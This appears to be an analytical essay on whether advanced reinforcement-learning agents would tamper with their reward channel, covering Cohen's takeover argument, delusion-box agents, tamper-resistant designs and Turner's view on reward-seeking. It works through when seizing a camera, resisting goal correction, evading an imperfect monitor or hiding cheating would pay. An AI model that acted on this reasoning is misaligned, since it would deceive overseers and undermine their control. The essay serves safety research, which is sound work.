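Rat tails, law school rankings and thumbs-up buttons caused trouble because each measure left out something that people cared about. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a capable enough agent could cause a catastrophe even if its reward came from a perfect measure. The measurement has to reach the machine through something physical, such as a camera or a wire, and the agent might get more reward by taking control of that channel than by doing what its designers want. The cleaning robot that covered its lens interfered with its measurement by accident, whereas Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that works out where its reward comes from.

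### The box and the camera

In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly shows how good the world is compared with how good it could be. The box's owners point a camera at it, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward. A chess program starts with the rules of chess, but nobody can give this agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn from experience how its actions affect its reward.

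After a while, two hypotheses about the reward fit everything that has happened. The box hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that it is the number the camera records. The two numbers have always been equal because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera. But an agent that believes the box hypothesis will try to improve the world, while one that believes the camera hypothesis will try to control what the camera records.

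The agent can test whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper has a 1 written on it, the box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera hypothesis predicts a reward of 1. The agent will receive 1, because the reward reaches it only through the camera, and this refutes the box hypothesis. The agent might then consider the hypothesis that its reward is the number in the wire behind the camera, but that would only give it a different piece of equipment to seize.

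The owners could install a button that cancels the reward whenever they catch the agent cheating. The agent could then hypothesize that its reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen concedes that enough such complications might make the camera hypothesis too elaborate for the agent to take seriously, and says he would like researchers to look into it.

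A simple calculation shows when the test is worth making. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the camera hypothesis, r its average reward from normal work, c the reward it loses by testing, and N the number of steps it has left. If the camera hypothesis is right, and nobody interferes, the agent can get a reward of 1 on every later step. Testing then pays when

p(1 − r)N > c

With p = 0.1, r = 0.6 and c = 1, the agent should run the test if it has more than 25 steps left.

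### The six assumptions

The argument as a whole depends on six assumptions about sufficiently advanced agents, which Cohen defends in the interview and in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up hypotheses about an unknown environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
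3. It does not start with a strong bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If it has a rich enough range of actions, it can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
6. It can probably beat weaker opponents at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four lead the agent to run the test and then pursue what the camera sees. The last two allow it to take over the camera and keep people away from it.

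A chess program can earn far more reward than any human by trying to win at chess, without any hypothesis about where reward comes from. Cohen accepts this but argues that an agent that keeps meeting new tasks couldn't succeed this way. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, has to spend its first few attempts at each game finding out what raises the score. The example shows that a versatile agent must be able to investigate what produces its reward, but not that it will do so on tasks it already understands. Researchers such as Alex Turner deny that training on reward generally produces systems that pursue reward.

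Cohen does not think the second assumption must hold, since he has designed an agent that breaks it. He expects it to hold by default, because it is hard to be extremely competent without making sensible choices about what to find out. This argument is less convincing for a system trained to stay close to human behaviour, and Cohen concedes in his essay that some advanced agents might break the assumption by accident in this way.

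The third assumption also fails for the chess program. "The world is a chessboard and reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than "the world is a planet, on which a computer simulates chess and stores the result in a memory cell". In a common idealisation, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its initial probability. If the camera hypothesis takes 10 bits more than the box hypothesis, it starts out about 1,000 times less likely. With the numbers used above, testing the camera hypothesis is worthwhile if the agent has more than about 2,600 steps left, or 43 minutes at one step a second. With 30 extra bits, the agent would need to expect another 85 years of activity for the test to be worthwhile.

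Cohen replies that an agent doing useful work in the world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the camera hypothesis requires very little extra information. Developers could instead keep their agents in small artificial worlds, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. But Cohen argues that a very advanced agent would be better than people at picking out such problems, so its operators would have little reason to confine it to one. An agent that dismissed reasonable hypotheses without considering them would also be worse at everything else. These are good reasons to expect the number of extra bits to be small, but it is unclear how anyone would count them for a neural network, and the difference between 10 and 30 bits matters enormously in the calculation.

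Testing could lose the agent a lot of reward if people switch it off as soon as they see it holding paper over the camera. Cohen replies that a brilliant agent could choose from a vast number of possible experiments, so anyone who thinks that all of them would sacrifice a lot of reward has to explain why. For agents that care only about the near future, any test would use up a relatively large share of the reward they care about. A bigger difficulty is that some agents stop receiving reward after training, as language models usually do, and can't run the test at all. Cohen acknowledges in the essay that the original paper left this out.

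Cohen expects developers to want agents that keep learning from reward. He also argues that an agent that could never tell whether its reward depended on the number on the box or the number the camera sees would hedge. It would put a 1 in front of the camera and guard it, while also devoting vast resources to raising the number on the box. Since the box measures how good the world is, people might benefit greatly.

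The fifth assumption relies on the weak inference that something is probably possible if nobody has proved it impossible. Nobody can prove that no series of emails would persuade every government to surrender, but that is hardly a reason to think such a series exists. Cohen's essay cites a 2002 role-playing experiment by Yudkowsky to support the idea that words alone could give an agent power. Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to persuade people playing its operators to give it more access to the world. Two out of three agreed, although they had expected to refuse. But three people is a tiny sample, and they risked nothing by agreeing.

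Developers could also restrict what an agent can do. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an agent that is sealed in a room with its operator and tries to maximize only the reward it receives before the door opens. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it can gain no more of that reward. Cohen thinks that such a room could work, but that few developers would accept the inconvenience unless the law required it.

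People might defend themselves with other advanced AI systems, which would make the sixth assumption less threatening. Cohen answered in the Hear This Idea interview that the most advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for the others forever if they don't interfere. They would have no reason to refuse, and the agent could protect their reward along with its own, since a defence against comets protects two cameras about as well as one. This works only if the defending systems also want to control their own reward. A system that imitated a conscientious human guard would have no reason to accept the deal.

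### Whether such an agent would be as harmless as an addict

An agent that has taped a 1 over its camera seems to have the most reward it can get. It might then stop acting on the world, in which case the worst result would be a useless machine.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examined a similar situation in 2011. They gave idealised agents with unlimited computing power a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They considered four kinds of agent:

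| What the agent seeks | What it does with the delusion box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Sets its reward to 1 permanently |
| A goal that it recognises from its observations | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Correct predictions | Feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge | Mostly avoids it, since it learns nothing from its own output |

For the reward-seeking agent, let P be the probability that it gives to the existence of a working delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using one. Trying the box is worth at least P per step. Not trying it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore starts to use the box, at the latest, when

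P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If it expects an average reward of 0.5, it needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau compare this with human drug use, but note that the reward-seeking agent needs to falsify only one number, so it can still see the rest of the world and reason about it. In a second version of the model, the environment can also overwrite the agent's code, for instance with a "simpleton" program that always gets zero reward. The agent then gets full reward for exactly as long as its code remains intact, so it does best by behaving like an agent that aims only to survive.

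Ring and Orseau proved this equivalence only for a special case, and they describe most of their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems. Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), also notes that the arguments about the delusion box are not complete proofs. An agent that seeks to survive also need not attack anyone, since Ring and Orseau suggest that their goal-seeking agent might find safety by hiding or negotiating as well as by eliminating threats.

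In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argue that a reward-maximising agent would never stop trying to raise the probability that its camera will see a 1 for ever. An asteroid, cosmic rays or meddling humans could damage the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to reduce these risks. They therefore expect it to compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, including the energy they need to grow food.

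Cohen gave the example in the Hear This Idea interview of a comet defence that might raise the agent's chance of full reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. A person would probably think this wasn't worth the effort, but the agent has no reason to save effort unless wasting it lowers its reward. One of the hosts objected that an agent clever enough to build a comet defence could more easily alter its own code to give itself full reward. Cohen replied that it would still have to stop people from switching off the computer.

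This answers the comparison with an addict well if the agent cares about the distant future and will act on any improvement, however small. But trying to take over the world is also risky. If quiet tampering has a 95 per cent chance of never being disturbed and a takeover has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, the agent should stay quiet. The chance of being left alone may be very low, however, because owners are unlikely to tolerate a machine that has stopped working. Still, the argument predicts a takeover only by an agent that is confident of winning, and Cohen himself doubts that less advanced agents would try.

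Training is also unlikely to make an agent care about such tiny improvements. A difference of one in a million affects about one training episode in a million, so it would hardly change which behaviour training strengthens. An agent that explicitly calculated its expected reward could pursue such an improvement without any practice, but a network that had only learned habits that earn reward might stop at taping over the camera.

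### The 39 per cent estimate

Cohen wrote the follow-up essay for a competition run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. It estimates the chance that AI ever causes an existential catastrophe, given that developers build human-level AI by 2070. The essay lists five ways to survive and gives each a probability:

| Way to survive | Probability |
|---|---|
| Governments enforce laws against dangerous agents | 20% |
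| One group, or a small alliance, stops everyone else without very advanced AI | 15% |
| Such a group stops everyone else with very advanced AI that breaks an assumption | 13% |
| Hardly anyone is careless enough to build a dangerous agent | 3% |
| Careless groups build very advanced agents, but every agent happens to break an assumption | 10% |
| Total | 61% |

That leaves a 39 per cent risk. Cohen calls the probabilities deliberately optimistic, and adds them as if no two of the five possibilities could happen together, which gives the highest possible chance of survival. If the five were independent, the same probabilities would give a risk of about 52 per cent.

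The 10 per cent in the last row is low because a single agent that breaks none of the assumptions could be fatal. Cohen gives a 40 per cent chance that at least 40 per cent of the agents will break the second assumption, but only a 5 per cent chance that at least 90 per cent of them will. Even then, up to one agent in ten could satisfy it, and each of those agents would have to break another assumption.

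The result changes point for point with each of these probabilities. Raising the last row from 10 to 50 per cent would bring the total to 101 per cent, and the method would no longer give any minimum risk. The first three rows, which contribute 48 of the 61 points, are mainly judgements about politics and policing. The original paper's peer reviewers assessed an argument about what follows if the six assumptions hold. They did not assess Cohen's later estimates of how likely people are to avoid them, although Cohen's essay emphasises that the paper passed peer review. The 39 per cent figure is useful as a record of what one well-informed researcher believed, and readers who disagree with it can see which numbers they would have to dispute.

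### Agents that judge plans by their current reward function

Some researchers have tried to design agents that have no reason to tamper. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish between tampering with the program that computes the reward and tampering with the information that program receives. They doubt that hiding or encrypting the program would stop a sufficiently capable agent, so they look for designs in which the agent wouldn't benefit from changing it. Hutter also co-wrote the paper on the box and the camera.

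An ordinary agent expects to receive whatever reward the program gives in future, so it gains by rewriting the program to be more generous. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 that an agent should instead judge every imagined future by the reward function it has now. If Sₜ is the state of the world at step t and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that step, an agent planning at step k changes what it maximises from

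Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) to Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Suppose the cleaning robot considers rewriting its program to award a million points a day for doing nothing. The plan scores zero under its current program, which awards points for clean rooms, because the rooms would stay dirty.

Designers may also want to correct a faulty reward function, and an agent of this kind might resist. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a small grid world, the designers want the agent to move diamonds to a goal area, but the program mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also walk onto squares that change the settings directly.

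| Agent | Best behaviour in the grid world |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it receives | Changes the settings to reward both, and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current reward function and plans around future changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores future changes when planning | Neither avoids the user nor changes the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds |

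The agent that plans around future changes protects its faulty goal because it predicts that it would stop collecting rocks if the goal were corrected. The agent that ignores future changes has no reason to prevent a correction, since it plans as if it will always have its present goal. Ignoring future changes removes the incentive to tamper with the reward function only if that function affects nothing except the agent's own choices. If people or other machines could inspect the reward function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

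None of this would protect the camera, because an unaltered program still gives full reward for a false picture. To address this, Everitt and colleagues turn to Hibbard's proposal to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its observations. An agent that has taped pictures of diamonds to its lens knows they are only pictures, so it gets no reward for them. But the program has to interpret those beliefs correctly, so someone would need to find out which activity in the robot's network amounts to believing that the rooms are clean.

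Cohen objects in an essay that this solution works only if designers can supply a perfect model of the world by hand. This objection seems too strong, because Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to learn its own model as long as the program can interpret it. They claim only that this is possible in principle and leave practical algorithms and experiments to future work. They also point out that an agent with no reason to tamper may still have a badly chosen reward.

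### Designs meant to break an assumption

Cohen and colleagues also discuss approaches that might make one of their six assumptions false. Cohen would most like developers to build systems that only imitate people, by predicting what a human would do and then doing it. No human has taken over the world, so an imitator that tried to would be making an obvious mistake. Some researchers argue that a very advanced imitator might make such mistakes deliberately, but in the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen said he had found none of their arguments convincing.

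Many developers want AI that does better than people, and the main drawback of imitation is that it offers little prospect of this. In his essay, Cohen objects to calling reinforcement learning on a language model "alignment", because it may give an incentive to seek power to an imitator that had none. A penalty for moving away from the original model could keep the system safe. But Cohen notes that OpenAI set the strength of that penalty according to how well the model performed, and he predicts that the penalty will be relaxed as reinforcement learning improves.

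A quantilizer that uses a human as its trusted policy is a compromise between imitating the human and maximising reward. *When to use quantilization* explains another of Jessica Taylor's results: if designers limit how much more often than the human a system may take any given action, no method scores higher on the measured goal than a quantilizer.

The guarantee fails if the system's model of the human is imperfect. Suppose no human would ever take a certain disastrous action, but the model can't rule it out and gives it a probability of one in a million. A quantilizer that samples from the top trillionth of actions might then take the disastrous one every time. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen suggested an imitator that assigns probability only to actions it is confident a human would take, and asks for another demonstration when it is unsure. This would address the problem, but people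 would have to keep supplying demonstrations in unfamiliar situations, where the system could be most useful.

A pessimistic agent considers several models of the world that fit its experience. It judges each plan by the model in which that plan turns out worst, and then picks the plan with the best worst case. With some invented numbers:

| Plan | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Worst case |
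|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work as usual | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Cover the camera | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |

An agent that gave the three models equal weight would cover the camera. The pessimistic agent works as usual, because in model C the experiment goes badly. This agent violates the second assumption, since it turns down an experiment that looks worthwhile on average. When every plan looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act in its place and learns from what happens. Cohen said on Hear This Idea that in theory such an agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor.

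The agent's safety and performance depend on how pessimistic it is. If it considers too few models, none of them may predict a bad outcome from a dangerous plan, and if it considers too many, it may never do better than its mentor. Cohen's design is also an idealisation that nobody could run in full, and he said he was having trouble building a practical version. He was more hopeful about RAMBO, a method that Marc Rigter and colleagues had developed independently. It trains a policy to maximise reward in a model of the environment, while the model is trained to minimise that reward and still fit past data.

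In an assistance game, the system receives no reward. It treats people's actions as evidence of what they want, and tries to achieve that while remaining uncertain about it. In Everitt and colleagues' grid world, such an agent goes straight to the user to find out whether to collect rocks or diamonds. They show that, under assumptions like those for the other designs, the agent's only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make that feedback more informative. Designers would mostly want this, though it could also lead the agent to interrogate people against their will.

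The designers must give the agent a theory of how people's behaviour reflects their wishes, because the agent never observes those wishes and so can't learn the theory from experience. One common theory is that people act more or less rationally to get what they want. The agent will draw the wrong conclusions from this theory if it has interfered with the feedback, because the altered data no longer reflect anyone's choices.

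Cohen argues that assistance games also have a version of the camera problem, because the system sees human actions only after a device has recorded and sent them. The system might hypothesize that people act to achieve good things, or that they act to get human-like actions recorded in the machine. If it believed the second hypothesis, it would take over the recording equipment and fill it with such actions. But in the Hear This Idea interview, he conceded that an agent is more likely to dismiss this hypothesis from the start than the one about the camera and the box. A system that has learned about human history has good reason to dismiss it, because people were acting in human ways long before any machine could record them.

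## Whether systems trained by reward come to want it

Cohen's agent seizes the camera because it cares about its future reward. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but that doesn't mean the trained system wants reward, or even knows that it receives any. A system that doesn't want reward has no reason to tape a 1 over the camera's lens, however capable it is.

### Being shaped by reward and wanting it

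A system can be related to reward in at least four ways:

- Reward shapes it: past rewards have changed how it behaves.
- It predicts reward: something inside it estimates how much reward is coming.
- It acts on beliefs about reward: it would behave differently if it believed that something else earned reward.
- It values reward for its own sake: it would give up other things to get reward.

A dog that has learned to sit for treats expects a treat when it sits, and may ignore a trainer who has none. The treats have shaped its habits, and it acts on something like a belief about them. But the reward, as a computer scientist would use the word, is closer to a signal that food sets off in the dog's brain than to the treat itself, and the dog presumably has no beliefs about that signal.

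A chess program trained by playing against itself estimates its chance of winning from each position, which amounts to predicting its reward. It doesn't represent the computer that records the result, so it can't plan to change the record. A person who declines an addictive drug does know about reward, and she stays away from the drug because she correctly predicts that it would be intensely rewarding.

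| | Shaped by reward | Predicts reward | Acts on beliefs about reward | Values reward for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Yes | Yes | About treats, not about its brain | No sign of it |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Person who declines a drug | Yes | Yes | Yes, by avoiding it | Not enough to take the drug |

In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Julia Haas uses a cup of coffee to explain the difference between reward and the prediction of reward. Drinking the coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding has a high expected value because it leads to the coffee. Brains seem to make such predictions too. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that the firing of dopamine neurons closely follows a standard learning algorithm that tracks whether things turn out better or worse than expected.

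Haas also describes a puzzle about where an animal's rewards come from. A game gives its player points, but an animal that eats an apple receives no score from outside, so its brain has to work out how rewarding the taste is. An AI system's reward usually comes from a separate program, which the system could in principle learn about and interfere with.

### Turner's case that reward is not the goal

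In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that training by reward does not generally produce a system whose main goal is reward. He called a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

Turner's first example is someone going out for pizza with friends. The taste sets off a reward in her brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. These might include "it'll be fun to see my friends", "the pizza shop is nearby" and the routine for taking out her wallet. If she had been thinking about how the pizza would activate her reward circuitry, the reward would have strengthened that thought too, but most people think about pizza and friends. Turner describes reward as chiseling grooves into a system's thinking, and the grooves follow whatever the system was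 already thinking about.

Turner then imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens the robot's ability to spot rubbish, pick it up and carry it. Later the robot learns what the button does. Pressing the button itself would only make it more inclined to press buttons, which it has never learned to care about. If it cares about putting rubbish away, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because a robot obsessed with buttons would collect less rubbish. His colleague Quintin Pope remarked that the robot might still want control of the button, to stop people from changing its values.

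Turner argues that training need not eventually produce systems that aim at reward, even though it keeps whatever earns the most reward. Turner's analogy is evolution, which selected animals for passing on their genes but did not give them that goal. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that always accompanies it. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training favours an interest in red things just as strongly as an interest in reward.

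Some theorems guarantee that certain learning methods end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner points out that these theorems require conditions that real systems don't meet. If they applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine rewarding enough would end up crossing the world to get it. A real system never tries most of the actions available to it, and would soon destroy itself if it tried them all.

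Turner makes some concessions that weaken his case. He thinks most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, so humans do seem to care about something like reward. He expects capable systems to have some weaker values of this kind too. He also said in 2022 that he had not yet analysed language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Unlike the robot, a language model might therefore already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement could strengthen.

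### Cohen's reply and the human analogy

Cohen replied to this view in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* with the example of an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another. His opponents answered on Twitter that the agent could, like people, start with some idea of what counts as success and revise it as it plays. Cohen said that if reward measures success, finding out what causes success is finding out what causes reward. He argued that an agent that had learned to do this in new games would try it elsewhere and find that it works there too.

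An agent can search widely for whatever raises its score without valuing reward for its own sake. A person playing an unfamiliar game tries to raise the score on the screen, but she doesn't usually try to raise the dopamine in her brain or keep caring about the score after she stops playing. For an AI system, the score and the reward used in training may be the same number, which makes it easier to go from pursuing the score to valuing reward. But the system could still treat the score as evidence of what the task is, much as the player does.

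Cohen thinks the comparison with people is misleading. It would support Turner only if people got all their goals from reinforcement learning, and Cohen says his opponents assume they do. People are born with many drives. Most, for instance, feel sexual attraction before any sexual experience could have rewarded it. If evolution built many human goals directly into the brain, it's no surprise that people don't pursue reward above everything else, and we can learn little from them about a machine trained only on reward.

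This is a fair objection to the analogy, but Turner's point about selection doesn't depend on the analogy. Cohen's explanation may also be reassuring about language models, which get much of their behaviour from predicting human writing rather than from reward. If innate drives keep people from becoming pure reward-seekers, what a model has learned from text might do the same for the model, although reinforcement learning could gradually undo this.

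### Agents that plan

Turner later added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly, without having it plan using a model of the world. A planning agent predicts how much reward each of several plans would bring and carries out the best one. It optimises predicted reward by design, even if nobody has ever rewarded it for thinking about reward. Turner agrees that AIXI, an idealised planner with unlimited computing power, would kill everyone and seize its reward, but he doubts that real systems will resemble it.

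But a planner with limited experience may predict reward badly. Suppose the cleaning robot has a planner and has never covered its camera. Every day so far, its reward has equalled the number of clean rooms. If its predictor has learned to count clean rooms, it will predict a reward of 0 for covering the camera and leaving the rooms dirty. If the predictor has learned how the camera works, it will predict 10, and the robot will fetch a cloth to cover the camera. Both predictors fit all past experience equally well, as Yudkowsky's two rules for recognising smiles did.

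The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the same distinction using the person who declines a drug. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he separates the reward function, which determines what is rewarding, from the value function, the brain's learned estimate of how good a plan is. Taking the drug would score high on the reward function, but it scores low on the value function, which controls the decision. Some alcoholics even change their reward function to match their values by taking disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

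In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes pictures a planning system as an agent with desires and a demon that manipulates them. The agent acts on its current desires. The demon brings those desires closer to the reward function, but only after it has seen the results of a plan. If the plan was to rewrite the reward function or copy the system to another computer, the correction comes too late.

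Planning therefore makes Cohen's conclusion more plausible but doesn't guarantee it. A planner that cares only about its reward, and accurately understands where that reward comes from, would behave as he describes. Other planners might care about clean rooms, or something nobody intended.

### Why reward hacking does not settle the dispute

By 2025, language models were often cheating on programming tasks, and people asked Turner whether this had proved him wrong. He replied in an essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, that people use "reward hacking" to mean two different things. One is gaming the specification, as when a model passes the tests by writing the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem. The other is optimising for reward, where a model tries to raise the reward signal itself, for example by rewriting the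 function that computes it. Turner thinks almost everything observed so far is of the first kind.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle its motive either. If it writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may mean only that it wants to do well. It may also be imitating what it has read about AI, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake.

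Turner nevertheless considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. Language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it. Their training data also includes claims that clever AI systems always want reward, and they might come to see themselves that way. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimiser by itself. To refute him, he says, researchers would have to show a system that, after standard training, interferes with its reward signal and chooses reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time, in many kinds of task.

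That is a demanding test, and a system could be dangerous without meeting it. A commenter on the essay suggested that in some programming contexts OpenAI's o3 wants to "solve the task", where the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. The commenter didn't think o3 would short-circuit its own reward. But if later models wanted to solve the task no matter what, they could be unsafe for much the same reasons as a pure reward optimiser. Turner's distinction helps predict whether a system would tamper with its grader, but it matters less for other harms, such as the system breaking into someone's server while working on a task.

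### Theories of agency and desire

A more basic question is whether such systems want anything at all. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Machine learning, functions and goals* that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, unlike those trained by supervised learning, which learn to reproduce given answers. Both kinds of system learn to produce suitable outputs, but in reinforcement learning, training also depends on what those outputs lead to. A system can therefore learn to choose outputs that affect its later inputs in ways that help it do well over a whole episode. By this standard, a language model that has only learned to predict text is not an agent, though reinforcement learning on long tasks could turn it into one.

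In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin distinguishes degrees of agency. Systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. Those that also use a model of their environment to plan ahead may reasonably be said to act for reasons, as when a robot fetches a cloth because it foresees earning ten points. Butlin's account makes it reasonable to speak of such a robot's goals, but doesn't determine whether its goal is points or clean rooms.

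In their 2014 book *In Praise of Desire*, Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue that to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, meaning that representing it helps to drive a certain kind of learning. They see pleasure and the urge to act as typical effects of a desire, not as what makes it a desire. On this theory, a machine could have desires without having feelings or a body.

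The theory also implies that a system usually desires something other than the learning signal. A dog desires the treat because its representation of the treat triggers learning. In the cleaning robot, the trigger is the camera program's finding that a room has no dirt. If the program counts as part of the robot, the robot desires a picture without dirt. If it counts as part of the environment, the robot's own network may have no desires at all, since it only receives the results of an evaluation made outside it. To desire reward itself, a system would need to represent the fact that it is being rewarded and learn from that representation.

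On a strict reading of the theory, a language model with fixed parameters has no desires while people are using it, because nothing it represents changes its network after training. But it might plan and act exactly as it would if it had them.

Haas says less about artificial systems. She assumes that minds like ours assign rewards unconsciously, and leaves open how. That fits Turner's view that a creature can learn from reward throughout its life without having reward as its goal. We can't tell from any of these theories whether a particular language model would cheat or tamper with its grader, because that depends on how the model behaves in situations its training didn't cover.

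### What training can select for

Training can strengthen at least four kinds of goal. Suppose developers reward a coding model when its program passes a set of tests.

| The model's goal | If the tests contain a loophole | If it believes that nobody is scoring it |
|---|---|---|
| The intended goal, working code | Ignores the loophole | Writes working code |
| A correlate, passing tests | Uses the loophole | Still tries to pass any tests it finds |
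| Reward itself | Uses the loophole if it thinks the grader won't object | Has no particular reason to do anything |
| Another goal, served by scoring well | Uses the loophole if that seems safe | Pursues the other goal |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the study by Højmark and colleagues, describes a well-known case in which an agent learned to do something that only correlated with what was rewarded. Researchers rewarded the agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin.

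The last two rows correspond to terminal and instrumental reward-seeking. In training, both can behave exactly like a model with the intended goal. A high score is the terminal reward-seeker's final goal, while the instrumental one seeks a high score so that it can do something else when it gets the opportunity. Experiments meant to measure reward-seeking have not yet given consistent results. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) could not reproduce the effect that Højmark and colleagues had reported in Olmo 3, an open model.

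When two goals lead to the same score, training does not directly favour either. Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's attempts come from reasoning about the grader and the rest from trying to do the task as intended. In a simplified picture, each round of training multiplies each group's share by its average score, then rescales the shares so they total 100 per cent. If both groups score 0.8, reasoning about the grader stays at 1 per cent. If attempts that reason about the grader score 0.9 and the others score 0.8, the two become equally common after 39 rounds. If no attempt ever comes from reasoning about the grader, its share stays at zero, as Turner would expect.

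Reward-seeking becomes more common mainly where the grader and the designers disagree, or where thinking about the grader helps a model work out an unclear task. Better graders should therefore reduce both cheating and the pressure towards reward-seeking. In real training, however, a change that helps on one task also affects behaviour on others, so how common reward-seeking becomes won't follow such a simple rule. The debate has relied mostly on qualitative arguments, so Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common.

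### When breaking the rules pays

Developers often try to correct a flawed reward by adding a penalty for breaking safety rules. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives this creates for an agent that is rewarded for accomplishing a mission and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule.

Suppose that success earns 1, and the agent succeeds 40 per cent of the time if it keeps to the rules and 90 per cent of the time if it breaks them. The penalty for getting caught is 2, and the monitor catches a violation with probability d. The expected rewards are

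within the rules: 0.4

outside the rules: 0.9 − 2d

Breaking the rules has a higher expected reward than following them if 0.9 − 2d > 0.4, so d, the chance of getting caught, must be below 25 per cent. If an agent that gets caught also loses its reward for success, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent.

Even if a monitor catches 40 per cent of violations, so that the average violation earns only 0.1, some kinds of violation can still earn more than obeying the rules. If the monitor catches only 5 per cent of one kind, for example, that kind earns 0.8 on average, twice as much as obeying. Training will strengthen that behaviour if the agent ever tries it. Baum therefore argues that more training can make a system less safe, as the system gets better at evading its monitor.

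The same incentives affect how a system treats rules. It could take a rule against using other people's passwords as evidence of what its designers care about, and conclude that it shouldn't break into accounts by other means either. Or it could treat the rule as an obstacle and look for a way round it. Training that rewards violations favours the second attitude.

Reward can also favour motivated reasoning, even if nobody grades the reasoning. A train of thought that ends with "this rule can't have been meant for test accounts" leads to the action that gets more reward, so training strengthens the thought along with the action. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) provides some experimental support for this. It found that as reward training went on, models increasingly used such reasoning to justify behaviour that contradicted their written principles.

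Developers could add separate training in which the system practises following safety rules. Baum warns that a system able to tell this training from its ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rules only during the training. It would then give excellent answers to questions about safety but break the rules during its ordinary tasks.

Raising the penalty to 10 lowers the threshold in the example from 25 to 5 per cent, but *TAP* (2026) explains why larger penalties may do little under GRPO, a common training method. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task by taking each attempt's reward, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's spread. If seven attempts out of eight earn 1 and the monitor catches the eighth, the eighth ends up about 2.6 standard deviations below average, whether the penalty is 2 or 200. In experiments with penalties four and eight times as large,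 agents in risky situations still usually committed a violation and rarely checked before acting.

Penalties can also turn open cheating into hidden cheating. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models the choice between them. Suppose that a successful cheat earns a reward of 1 and that hiding it takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.2. Without a penalty, open cheating is worth 1 and hidden cheating 0.8. If a cheat forfeits its reward when caught, and 60 per cent of open cheats and 10 per cent of hidden ones are caught, open cheating is worth 0.4 on average and hidden cheating 0.7.

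If cheating earns no reward even when it goes unnoticed, for instance because the developers have closed the loophole, neither kind is worth the effort. Developers could also reward a system for honestly reporting that it couldn't do a task. In this example, that reward would have to be about 0.7 to compete with hidden cheating. A reward that high might lead the system to give up on tasks that are difficult but possible.

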